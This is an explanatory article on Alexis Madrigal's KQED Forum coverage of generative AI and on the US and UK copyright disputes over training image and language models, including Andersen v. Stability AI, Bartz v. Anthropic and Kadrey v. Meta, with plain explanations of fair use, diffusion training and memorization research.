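# Alexis Madrigal, KQED's Forum and the dispute over generative AI and artists' copyright

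## Madrigal, Forum and the copyright question

Alexis Madrigal is a journalist in Oakland, California. He and Mina Kim co-host Forum, the live current affairs programme of the San Francisco public radio station KQED. Since 2022 the programme has several times covered generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing examples. Many of those examples are the work of living artists and writers. A good number of them object that nobody asked their permission or paid them, and some have sued. According to KALW's *Anthropic literary piracy settlement finalized* (2026), dozens of AI copyright suits are now before US courts, and the first major settlement, between a group of authors and the AI company Anthropic, won final approval in July 2026. Forum's first episodes on the subject aired in 2022 and 2023, before any US court had decided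 whether a company may train such software on other people's work without permission.

Madrigal came to radio from technology reporting. Climate One's *Alexis Madrigal* lists a staff job at Wired, the editorship of Fusion and a long connection with The Atlantic, where Madrigal co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled the states' pandemic figures. KQED's page for *Dream Machines*, a podcast Madrigal also presents, adds that Madrigal was a senior editor covering technology at The Atlantic. Madrigal has also written *Powering the Dream*, a history of green technology, and *The Pacific Circuit* (March 2025), about Oakland and trade across the Pacific. This background is strong on technology and its history but doesn't include practicing law or making a living from art or fiction, so Madrigal's discussions of copyright depend a good deal on the guests.

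### How an hour of Forum works

On most weekdays Forum puts out two episodes of about 55 minutes, each on its own subject. The software developer Simon Willison calls it a "live radio documentary and call-in show" in *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots*, a blog post about appearing as a guest in March 2023. An episode may have one guest, often an author with a new book, or a panel. KQED lined up five people for the end of the Hollywood actors' strike in November 2023, including a union negotiator and a newspaper reporter.

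Listeners play a major part in the programme, and the producers often give them a question in advance. For an hour on regretted pandemic purchases, KQED asked for emails and voice memos, and before one on literary translation it asked listeners whether they had ever tried it.

The host talks less than the guests but has more control over what the hour covers. An illustrator might call to complain that an image generator, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions, is producing work in her style. The host can ask a lawyer on the panel whether the law protects a style, ask an engineer where the training pictures came from, or ask the caller how many commissions she has lost. These are all fair questions, but they lead to quite different conversations. The host also frames the topic in the opening minute, may or may not notice when a guest dodges a question, and decides whether a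 caller's claim gets an answer before the next call.

### What survives of the broadcasts

KQED publishes a web page for an episode, usually with the audio. The page for 6 October 2026, KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), has the broadcast time, a summary, and a byline that Madrigal shares with Grace Won. It is dated 5 October, so the summary was written before the broadcast and can show what the producers meant to discuss, but not what anyone said.

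An episode summary also isn't a statement of the host's opinion. When KQED advertised an hour on the image generator DALL-E 2 in August 2022, it emphasized faked pictures and misinformation. It booked an expert on deepfakes and a policy researcher from OpenAI, which made the generator. Artists' pay was not the advertised subject, but someone may have raised it on air, which only the recording could confirm.

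The audio is the best record, though it sometimes needs a correction. Nine days before its DALL-E episode, Forum covered the FBI's search of Mar-a-Lago, and KQED later added an apology for mentioning a faked video of Ron DeSantis and Sean Hannity on the programme.

Only some interviews have transcripts, and software produces at least some of those. One example is KQED's transcript of *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, from Madrigal's podcast, which comes with a warning about errors. It gives Newitz's first name as "Analynus" and splits "San Franciscan" between the two hosts, attributing "San" to Madrigal and the rest to the novelist Robin Sloan. Such a transcript is useful for finding a passage, but the wording should be checked against the audio before it is quoted as Madrigal's.

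In the same conversation, Madrigal says outright that the AI boom is "a little more thrilling" than the last couple of San Francisco booms because there is a mystery at the centre of it, although the political backdrop is much grimmer. Madrigal is mimicking the people who build the systems when saying later that "we're just going to keep feeding it every word ever put out by humans", though out of context the line could be mistaken for a position on training data, the material from which a model learns. When Madrigal asks whether AI could develop without the trillions in investment, Newitz replies that far too much money is going into language models, but that is evidence only of Newitz's view. A host asks questions on behalf of listeners, sometimes ones the host thinks are wrong-headed, so only statements made in Madrigal's own voice can serve as evidence of what Madrigal thinks.

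KQED has itself used generative AI on the Forum archive. Lowell Robinson, the station's senior producer of voice and AI, describes the project in Current's *How KQED is enriching its ‘Forum’ archive with generative AI*. The tool, Ask Forum, runs on the chat platform Discord and uses a large language model, a system trained on text to predict what comes next. People can search for old episodes in ordinary language ("When was Rachel Maddow on?") and ask questions about any interview that has a transcript. The tool draws its answers mainly from the transcript, which Robinson says reduces "hallucinations", such as guests or topics that weren't in the episode. Robinson also promises that KQED will tell users when AI is involved.

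Robinson writes that the method ensures accurate answers but gives no test or error rate, so quotations from Ask Forum still need checking against the audio. The project searches KQED's own programmes and answers questions from them rather than training a new model on them, which makes it a much milder case than an image generator. Still, the voices in the archive are largely those of guests and callers, and the article does not mention whether anyone asked their permission.

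### Which hours were Madrigal's

Podcast listings of Forum give the guests and leave out the host. Sometimes another record fills the gap. A weekly digest from October 2023, for instance, has Mina talking to Rachel Maddow and Alexis to Emily Galvin-Almanza, who works with public defenders, while KQED's full-length entries for the same two interviews mention neither host. For the episodes that bear on generative AI and creative work, the position is this (dates for 2022 and late 2023 are those of the podcast feed):

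| Date | Episode | Guests | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | *DALL-E, Deepfakes and the New Frontier of Online Misinformation* | Hany Farid, Lama Ahmad | Not confirmed |
| 3 March 2023 | *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots* | Ted Chiang, Claire Leibowicz, Simon Willison | Madrigal, according to Willison |
| 17 October 2023 | *How Colleges are Navigating the New World of AI Chatbots* | Francesca Caparas, Beth McMurtrie, Jenae Cohn, Andrew Yu, Jennifer Tran | Not confirmed |
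| 14 November 2023 | *Hollywood Actors and Studios Reach Deal to End Historic Strike* | Eric Haywood, Eric Goins, Chris Candy, Marsalis Burton, Wendy Lee | Not confirmed |
| 15 November 2023 | *Why Brian Merchant, a Tech Columnist, Says He's a Luddite* | Brian Merchant | Not confirmed |
| 6 October 2026 | *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* | Kevin Roose | Madrigal, going by the byline |

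The October 2023 Forum hour on translators dealt with related issues, including poor pay and names missing from book covers, but its summary includes nothing about AI. Another Forum hour, KQED's *Scammers Pretended To Be Forum's Mina Kim. Here's Why* (2026), dealt with AI-assisted frauds against authors. The title identifies Kim as the person the scammers impersonated but doesn't establish who hosted the hour.

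Madrigal certainly hosted one Forum hour on generative AI and writing. He very probably hosted the Roose hour too, though its subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like a person's full range of abilities. No known Forum page lists him as host of an hour devoted to artists' copyright.

Madrigal's other work on AI for KQED is separate from Forum. In *Dream Machines revs up*, Sloan (2026) announced the first episode of a joint podcast with Madrigal on 14 August 2026 and called the project "public conversation, not industry capture". One episode, with the musician Camilo Landau, is about AI music. Landau was also a guest on KQED's *Dream Machines Radio Special* (2026), an hour of excerpts dated 2 November. Ericka Cruz Guevarra, not Madrigal, led KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?*, and Jess Love hosted KQED's *AI, Artists, and the Future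 of Creative Work from Life, Automated* (2026).

### The law in outline

Copyright gives the maker of a particular drawing, song or novel the exclusive right to copy that work, along with some related rights. It does not protect a style, as Shanti Escalante-De Mattei of ARTnews explains in KCRW's *Artist takes legal action alleging AI copies their creative style*.

An illustrator who lives on commissions and prints might keep 300 drawings in an online portfolio that anyone can view for free. A developer's software downloads them all and pairs each drawing with its caption. It uses these pairs, along with a vast number of others, to adjust the numbers inside an image generator until the generator can turn words into pictures. The downloads are copies, which is why training raises a copyright question. Without the illustrator's permission, the developer needs a legal justification for making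 them, and in the United States the usual one is fair use.

The example resembles a real case. Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, had been putting work on the online gallery DeviantArt for 20 years. The radio reporter Adrian Ma (2023) recounts that McKernan then discovered users had typed the artist's name into style prompts more than 12,000 times. Copyright gives little help with a complaint about such prompts, which concerns style, but the downloading is a separate question.

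Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act a judge weighs four factors together, case by case, and the developer has the burden of showing that the use was fair. Applied to the portfolio:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Copying drawings to teach software general patterns is a different purpose from the illustrator's, which helps the developer, while doing it to sell pictures to the same clients hurts.
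2. **Nature of the copied work.** Drawings are imaginative work, nearer the core of copyright than a table of tide times, and this helps the illustrator.
3. **Amount taken.** The developer took all 300 drawings whole, which counts against fair use unless the new purpose really required whole works.
4. **Effect on the market.** If clients now type a prompt where they used to commission a drawing, the illustrator has a loss to point to.

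Judges have since disagreed about whether a loss counts under the fourth factor when the competing pictures don't copy any particular drawing. Evidence of the loss matters too, whatever the formal burden of proof. A group of authors lost to Meta in 2025 because they lacked such evidence, according to WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

Most of the argument, though, has been about the first factor and the word "transformative". The Supreme Court adopted the term in 1994, in a case over 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and the more transformative it is, the less the other factors weigh against it. The Court narrowed the idea in 2023. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith,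 and Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The majority held that a new look was not enough when both pictures served to illustrate magazine articles about Prince.

The outcome for the portfolio therefore depends heavily on how one describes the software's purpose. Learning what drawings in general look like is very different from selling prints, but supplying illustrations to order is what the illustrator does for a living. Both descriptions fit the same software, and the statute doesn't specify which one a judge should prefer.

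Whether a use is transformative does not alone settle whether it infringes copyright, because the other fair use factors also matter, as does the source of the copies. Defenders of the technology sometimes treat transformation as decisive. Williams, in *AI and Artists’ IP*, quotes one who says a transformative work is "not a violation of copyright". Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* recounts that the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic found training on lawfully acquired books "quintessentially transformative" but refused to excuse the company's keeping of pirated ones.

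People arguing about this, in a studio or in a courtroom, tend to confuse separate questions. Whether the training was lawful depends on whether fair use covers the copies the developer made. Whether an output copies a work depends on how a generated picture compares with one of the 300 drawings. A lawfully trained generator may still produce a near-duplicate, and one trained on stolen files may produce a picture that resembles nothing in the portfolio. The artists who sued in 2023 called image generators "21st-century collage tools" in their complaint, a phrase highlighted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). The phrase is effective partly because it blurs this distinction, since the copied material in a collage appears in the finished picture.

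Whether creators should be asked and paid is a separate question from whether the law requires it. The artists' lawyers, on a website that Williams quotes, object to the use of work "without consent, credit, or compensation". Fair use permits use without consent or compensation, so a developer can win on fair use without answering that complaint. People can also win a say over AI without a copyright ruling in their favour, as Hollywood's actors did when they went on strike and got AI safeguards into their 2023 contract.

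## Image generators and the visual artists' lawsuit, from 2022

Forum aired an hour on DALL-E 2 on 26 August 2022, four days after the London company Stability AI released a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. Mina Kim hosted, and her guests were Hany Farid, who studies faked images at UC Berkeley, and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI. KQED published an edited text of the interview, *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, about a month later.

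Ahmad explained that DALL-E had learned from a great many captioned images and could construct what a user described "entirely from scratch". The conversation then turned mostly to misuse. Ahmad said OpenAI had barred users from uploading pictures of people and had asked outside researchers to look for disinformation, bias and violent content before release. Farid praised these precautions but thought they hardly mattered, because Stable Diffusion had none and his lab had got a copy running in an hour. Google had also built a generator but would not release it, even to Farid for forensic work. Farid argued that the company with the fewest rules sets the standard for everyone. He liked a scheme for cameras that authenticate a picture as they take it. He had less faith in California's two deepfake laws, since a victim must prove intent to harm and the state cannot enforce them against someone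 in Romania.

In the edited text, Ahmad said DALL-E's benefits included changing how artists work and making it easier for people who can't use Photoshop to create images. Kim asked about the effect on manual and creative labour, and Farid replied that AI was disrupting creative tasks, "the one thing that we thought we had over the machines", before moving on to radiologists and programmers. Farid also said it was legitimate to ask how companies train these systems, but he was talking about racial bias in police data. Nobody in the edited text asks whose pictures OpenAI had used or whether the people who made them had agreed, but KQED cut the interview for length, so somebody may have asked on air.

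The gap is slightly odd, given that KQED's illustration was purple kittens snorkelling in the style of Picasso, or of Monet on the episode page, *DALL-E, Deepfakes and the New Frontier of Online Misinformation*. Illustrators were already objecting to similar prompts that used their own names. But KQED had booked Farid, a forensics expert, and his own explainer, Discover's *Text-To-Image AI*, also dwells on whether people will still trust photographs. He took up the art questions later, in *Art and the science of generative AI* (2023), an overview he wrote with Epstein, Hertzmann and at least eight others.

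### Madrigal's hour on Sora

Madrigal is not known to have hosted a Forum hour on still-image generators. The closest is KQED's *Deepfake Videos Just Got More Realistic…and More Dangerous*, which he hosted on 8 October 2025. It was about OpenAI's Sora, an app that makes short realistic videos from a typed sentence. Madrigal framed the subject much as Kim had three years earlier. He said in the introduction that people treat video as the best evidence that something happened, and that anyone with a phone could now make fake surveillance footage of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stealing from Target.

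The three guests had different worries. Jason Koebler of the technology news site 404 Media stressed how easy it had become to make a convincing fake. A year before, he had been to an AI film festival where films that people had laboured over looked worse than what Sora made in seconds. He also found the app "a little wholesome", because he knew that everything on it was fake, which he couldn't say of Instagram. The journalist Max Read admitted that his first thought had been to prank his friends. When Madrigal asked why OpenAI was doing this, Read suggested that it wanted to sell advertisements on a feed that people can't stop watching. Alice Marwick, who directs research at the institute Data & Society, objected to launching a social network and adding the safeguards afterwards, when Facebook's history had shown what would go wrong.

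Madrigal said that part of him was "just technically impressed", having watched video generators improve over a decade. He was commenting on the technology, not its training data. He asked listeners whether deepfakes would change how they used the internet, whether they had tried the tools, and what people working in AI thought of Sora. The published transcript stops there, at the first break, so it includes no callers.

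Madrigal's introduction also mentioned a video of SpongeBob SquarePants getting arrested, which wouldn't deceive anyone but raises a copyright issue because someone owns the character. Five days before the broadcast, Altman had promised on his blog to give the owners of characters more control over their use in Sora. The app already had a permission system for faces. Read described how users record themselves and then choose whether friends, or anyone at all, may put them in a video. The artists who had sued over image generators wanted something similar for drawings, but no one mentions this in the published part of the hour.

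### What a diffusion model does with a picture

The artists and the companies have been fighting more or less over whether image generators make pictures "from scratch," as Ahmad put it. DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney all use a method called diffusion, in which software adds random noise to pictures and trains a network to remove it.

Suppose one training picture is a photograph with the caption "lighthouse at dusk". To a computer the photograph is a long list of numbers, x₀. The training software draws an equally long list of random numbers, ε, which would look like the snow on an untuned television, and mixes the two:

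x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here t is the step number, often between 1 and 1,000, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The lighthouse is slightly grainy at an early step, and almost nothing of it remains by the last.

The software picks a step at random and gives the network the noisy picture, the step number and the caption. The network estimates the noise. Since the software added that noise itself, it can compare the estimate with the right answer and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the squared error a little smaller. It repeats this for billions of examples.

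To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates what part of it is noise, the software removes some of that, and the two steps repeat perhaps 50 times. There is no original picture under the noise, so the network in effect makes one up, using regularities it picked up in training. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and the software multiplies the difference between them, typically by about seven, to bring the picture closer to what the prompt describes.

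To save computation, Stable Diffusion first uses a separate network to compress each 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, then adds and removes noise on the smaller version. These compressed pictures are copies of the originals, but they are used during training and are not stored in the finished model.

The pictures came through LAION, a non-profit project run by Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg. According to an August 2023 Associated Press report on KQED's website, LAION publishes an index of links to images and does not store the images. Each entry consists of a web address and the text that accompanied the picture, and the largest version had 5.85 billion entries. Developers who want to train on the pictures have to download them from those links, so the copying that matters most in the American lawsuit is the developers'. LAION was not a defendant in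 that case. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued it in Hamburg over the copy it had made while checking his picture against its description, and lost at first instance in 2024.

Artists could search the public index for their own work, but had no similar way to check what OpenAI had used. This probably helps explain why the first suit was against the makers of Stable Diffusion and related image generators rather than OpenAI, the company on Forum.

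### The complaint and the collage

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in the federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. It was a proposed class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of many in the same position. Andersen draws a webcomic, McKernan paints and illustrates, and Ortiz is a concept artist whose work includes the costume design for *Doctor Strange*. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. DeviantArt hosted artists' work but had recently launched its own image generator based on Stable Diffusion. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, became a defendant later.

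The artists' main claim was that the companies had infringed copyright by copying their pictures to train AI models. They also alleged that the outputs infringed copyright, that the companies had removed copyright notices and used artists' names for commercial gain, and that DeviantArt had broken its own terms of service. They asked for damages and a court order against using work without consent. Woods and Ma (2023) covered the dispute for NPR's national radio audience on 7 February in *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say*.

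Speaking to the Associated Press, Ortiz asked why a studio would pay an artist's salary if it could buy a subscription for $30 a month. Stability said in a court filing that its software creates "entirely new and unique images" that rarely if ever resemble the training pictures. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that there was "no arrangement in place" to pay artists.

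Calling the generators collage tools was both a slogan and a legal theory. If Stable Diffusion stores compressed copies of the training pictures and pastes them together, the model is itself an infringing copy and everything it produces derives from protected work. The artists would then hardly need to compare individual outputs with individual drawings.

This is inaccurate as a general account of the software. The first public version of Stable Diffusion was a file of about 4 gigabytes, and its developers had trained it on some 2.3 billion pictures. That leaves less than two bytes per picture, enough for one or two letters of text. The software also doesn't look up stored images when it responds to a prompt.

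In the same month as the lawsuit, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which directly tested whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce its training pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in the training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and searched the resulting 175 million images for matches. They found near-copies of 109 training pictures, so the model does contain some pictures, in the sense that the right prompt will reproduce them. But that is about one in 3,200 of the pictures tested, which were the ones most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had many duplicates in the training data, which is more likely for a film poster or a press photograph than for an illustrator's commission.

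In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues had looked for a looser kind of copying, including cases where only an object or a background recurs. They searched 12 million training pictures, a small fraction of the full training set, and nearly 2 percent of the images they generated closely matched something in them. This looser copying is closer to what people mean by a collage, and it is much more common than the reproduction of whole images.

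Later research has produced evidence on both sides. Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no face in common. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 100,000 faces in each set, the two networks produced nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise, which is very hard to explain if each was pasting together pieces of its own training pictures. But Kamb and Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), showed that some small diffusion models behave almost exactly like a formula that assembles new pictures from patches of training pictures. They call the result a patch mosaic, a term close to the artists' own phrase.

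Even so, the mosaic helps the artists only modestly. Their theory depends on protected expression surviving in the output, and a patch a few pixels wide contains almost none. Their best evidence is the memorised pictures, which show that a model can contain copies of particular works, but the artists would still have to show that it contains copies of theirs.

### The rulings so far

In his first ruling, on 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the US Copyright Office, which American law generally requires before a lawsuit. Orrick doubted that every output could be a derivative work, since the artists conceded that outputs were unlikely to match any training picture closely. Andersen, who had registered, kept her claim that Stability had copied her pictures for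 training. Orrick wrote that whether illegal copying had occurred in training, or occurs when the software runs, "cannot be resolved at this juncture" (quoted in Radio X, 2023). The artists' lawyers were pleased that their "core claim" was on "a path to trial". According to *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, by Ball, Lalla and colleagues for the law firm Fenwick, this was the first time a federal judge had ruled on a request to dismiss such claims, though the ruling did not bind other courts.

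The artists amended their complaint, adding plaintiffs, naming Runway as a defendant and making a better argument about what the model contains. On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims against all four companies go ahead and dismissed several others, including the one about copyright notices. According to NYU JIPEL, a student law journal at New York University, he accepted two theories as plausible: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both theories depend on the model containing the works in some form. The artists could point to the extraction research and to a boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. The boast wildly exaggerated what the technology could do, but it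 helped the plaintiffs' case.

"Plausible" is a low standard, because at this stage a judge takes the facts in a complaint as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Orrick said explicitly that much depended on facts he did not yet have. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as writing that the kind of infringement at issue "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". The ruling still mattered because it sent the case on to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The lawyer Barry Sookman counted about 26 AI copyright cases in American courts at the time and considered the decision important (Sookman, 2024).

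After a full trial, a British court has since answered the question about the model the other way. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability in London in 2023. During the trial in 2025, it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected that argument because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point over outputs that included its watermark. In 2026 it asked the Court of Appeal to reverse the copyright finding. As the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, the appeal leaves other issues open, including whether training in Britain without permission would be lawful.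 The High Court's reasoning would help Stability if an American judge found it persuasive, but it does not bind Orrick or excuse the copies made during training.

As of December 2026, almost four years after the American artists sued, the court has not ruled on fair use or allowed them to represent the many other artists whose pictures LAION indexed. After the 2024 ruling, the court expected a trial in September 2026. By early 2026, a hearing was planned for that November on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Orrick then moved the hearing to February 2027, and the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) remarked that the oldest of these suits was now last in line for a fair use ruling. On 28 September 2026, Orrick moved the hearing again, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes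 the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists had asked for both delays. At the same hearing, Orrick will consider whether they may represent a class.

Other picture owners have filed their own suits. Getty has a second suit against Stability, in California, where a judge dismissed one of its seven counts in April 2026 and let the rest proceed (Weld, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, 2026). The trial is due to start in January 2028 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025). EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, is suing over about 104,000 of its images. On 12 October 2026, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss that case. They argue that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic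 "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). If the court accepts the argument about the look, that would hurt illustrators too, since a recognisable look is a large part of what they sell.

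## Chatbots, books and the authors' lawsuits, from 2023

When Madrigal devoted a Forum hour to chatbots in early March 2023, no book author had yet sued over one. The authors' cases have since moved faster than the illustrators'. Two federal judges ruled on fair use for books in June 2025, and an appeals court decided a related case in September 2026.

The hour probably aired on 2 March, because Willison's note that he was on the show "this morning" is time-stamped 4:59 am on 3 March, four hours before Forum starts. On the KQED page he linked to, the producers described chatbots as "powered by their ingestion of huge chunks of writing from the internet". They planned to ask a writer, a coder and a policy expert what to make of a machine that can write in any style about anything. The summary doesn't mention the people whose writing was ingested. KQED published no transcript with the summary,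 so only the recording could show what each guest said and whether anyone mentioned permission.

The writer among the guests was Ted Chiang, a science fiction author. He had just published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), which gives some idea of what he could have contributed. The essay describes a German construction company whose photocopier altered a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled them all 14.13 because the machine saved space by storing one image for labels that looked alike. Chiang thought ChatGPT did something similar to the text of the web, keeping the gist, losing the exact words and filling the gaps with something plausible. He suspected that people would find it less impressive if it quoted its sources, since paraphrase looks like understanding.

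Chiang's essay is about reliability, but its argument both helps and hurts each side of the copyright dispute. If a chatbot is a compressed version of the web, authors can call it a copy, much as the artists did with Stable Diffusion. But copyright protects an author's wording, not ideas, so the blurring of exact wording that Chiang disliked also helps the companies in court.

Willison, the coder, knew more about training data than most programmers. In August 2022 he and the writer Andy Baio had built a search tool for 12 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion. Claire Leibowicz, the policy expert, worked at Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, news organisations and campaign groups. Days before the broadcast, the Partnership had issued guidelines on synthetic media, mostly about disclosure and the harm that fakes can do. Any of the three could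 have brought up the writers, but we can't assume that any of them did.

Madrigal has since spoken about the question the producers did advertise, whether fluent language implies intelligence. On his podcast in 2026, he said he used to think that only something conscious could use language so well. According to KQED's computer-generated transcript, he said the AI boom is "driving stakes through kind of cherished ideas" like that one. He was talking about the models' abilities rather than their makers' obligations to writers.

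### Lending a scanned book and training on one

In April 2023 Forum covered an actual copyright case, though it concerned a library. KQED's *Internet Archive Wants To Share Books Online* (2023) lists three guests: Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, a San Francisco non-profit; Sydney Johnson, a KQED reporter; and Tyler Ochoa, a law professor at Santa Clara University. The summary doesn't mention AI or name a host. Madrigal normally hosts the first hour and Kim the second, according to the TuneIn listing for KQED's *Forum*, but the episode page doesn't show which hour this was. It has no transcript either, so what the guests argued on air is as uncertain as it is for the chatbot episode.

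The Internet Archive practised controlled digital lending. It scanned a printed book, kept the paper copy on a shelf and lent the scan to one reader at a time. In March 2020, with libraries closed, it dropped the one-reader limit, and four publishers sued that June over 127 books. The Archive argued that both kinds of lending were fair use. A federal judge in New York rejected the defence for both in March 2023, as KQED's *SF-Based Internet Archive Is Fighting a Ruling That Could Change the Future* reported, and an appeals court agreed in September 2024. The publishers mainly argued that libraries could use the scans to avoid paying for ebook licences. The Archive says it has removed more than 500,000 books from lending because of the suit.

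Google had also scanned books without permission, more than 20 million of them, and won the fair use case over it. KQED's *Google Wins Fair Use Victory in Massive Book Scanning Project* covered the ruling in 2013. Google's users could search the text but saw only short snippets.

The two projects might have used much the same scan of a given novel, but they differed in whether anyone received the author's prose. The Archive's borrowers could read the whole novel and had no need to buy it, while Google's users learned which pages contained a search term. When a developer trains a language model on the scan, nobody reads it, so training looks more like search than lending. But a chatbot can also write a story that someone reads instead of the novel, which Google's search tool could not do.

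Madrigal is not known to have hosted a Forum hour about the authors' lawsuits or the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. He did host an hour with Newitz on the novella *Automatic Noodle*, in which robots open a noodle shop in San Francisco, and KQED's partial transcript begins with his introduction. Another Forum hour, *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence?*, had a panel of technology reporters, but its host is unconfirmed and copyright does not appear in its summary.

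### What a language model keeps of a book

Training software first splits a book into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A novel of 90,000 words comes to roughly 120,000 tokens. At each position the model takes the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then calculates a loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After "Call me", a model might give "Ishmael" a probability of 0.2, which gives a loss of 1.61. The software adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and if it eventually reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

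Training once on a novel changes a model's weights very little, and the next book pushes them in other directions. Most of what remains is what many books have in common, such as grammar or the way a detective questions a suspect. The weights have little room for anything else. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves less than a tenth of a bit per token, far too little to store the text exactly.

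But a passage that recurs hundreds of times in the training data pushes the weights the same way each time. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that models repeat more of their training text when the text is duplicated more often, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this for whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model a passage from a book and calculated the chance that it would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. For an even chance, a model must give the correct token a probability of nearly 99 percent on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey.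 Kadrey is the lead plaintiff against Meta, so his suit concerns a book that Meta's model can hardly reproduce. The model can probably reproduce little of most other working novelists' books either.

Newspapers have better evidence of copying. The Times's complaint included a hundred outputs nearly identical to its articles, according to the Federalist Society's *AI Meets Copyright*. OpenAI objected that the paper had obtained them with contrived prompts, some of which contained long extracts from the articles. According to the National Press Foundation, the Times then sought 20 million ChatGPT logs to show that people do use the chatbot to get past its paywall. In Germany, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the British decision on Stable Diffusion the same month, although lyrics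 were an unusually easy case because they appear all over the web.

### Two rulings in one week

In 2024, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to Wolters Kluwer, Anthropic had downloaded over 7 million books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it had also bought and scanned printed books.

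Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately. He held that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" (NPR, 2026), and compared the model to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" (SAN, *An AI bot used their words. Now, authors are demanding compensation*). He also allowed the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, because the company destroyed each paper copy and didn't distribute the scans, whereas the Internet Archive had lent its scans to the public. But he did not allow the pirated library, because Anthropic had meant to keep those files indefinitely, whether or not it trained on them, and a later fair use could not justify pirating them. He scheduled a trial on the piracy for December 2025, but Anthropic settled first.

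His ruling gave developers a reason to buy printed books. In NPR's *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (August 2026), Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media described an Amazon warehouse that scans books. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to help develop its products, and Maiberg believes AI training is one purpose among several. Authors earn nothing when companies buy second-hand copies.

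Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court in northern California, ruled on *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train Llama. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

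| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 23 June 2025 | *Kadrey v. Meta*, 25 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Shadow library downloads | A separate use, and not a fair one | Part of the training, so fair on this evidence |
| Repeated passages | The authors did not allege that any reached users | About 50 words at most, even with prompts designed to extract them |
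| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count as harm | Do not count as harm |
| Competition from AI-written books | Does not count as harm | Could decide a case, but these authors had almost no evidence |

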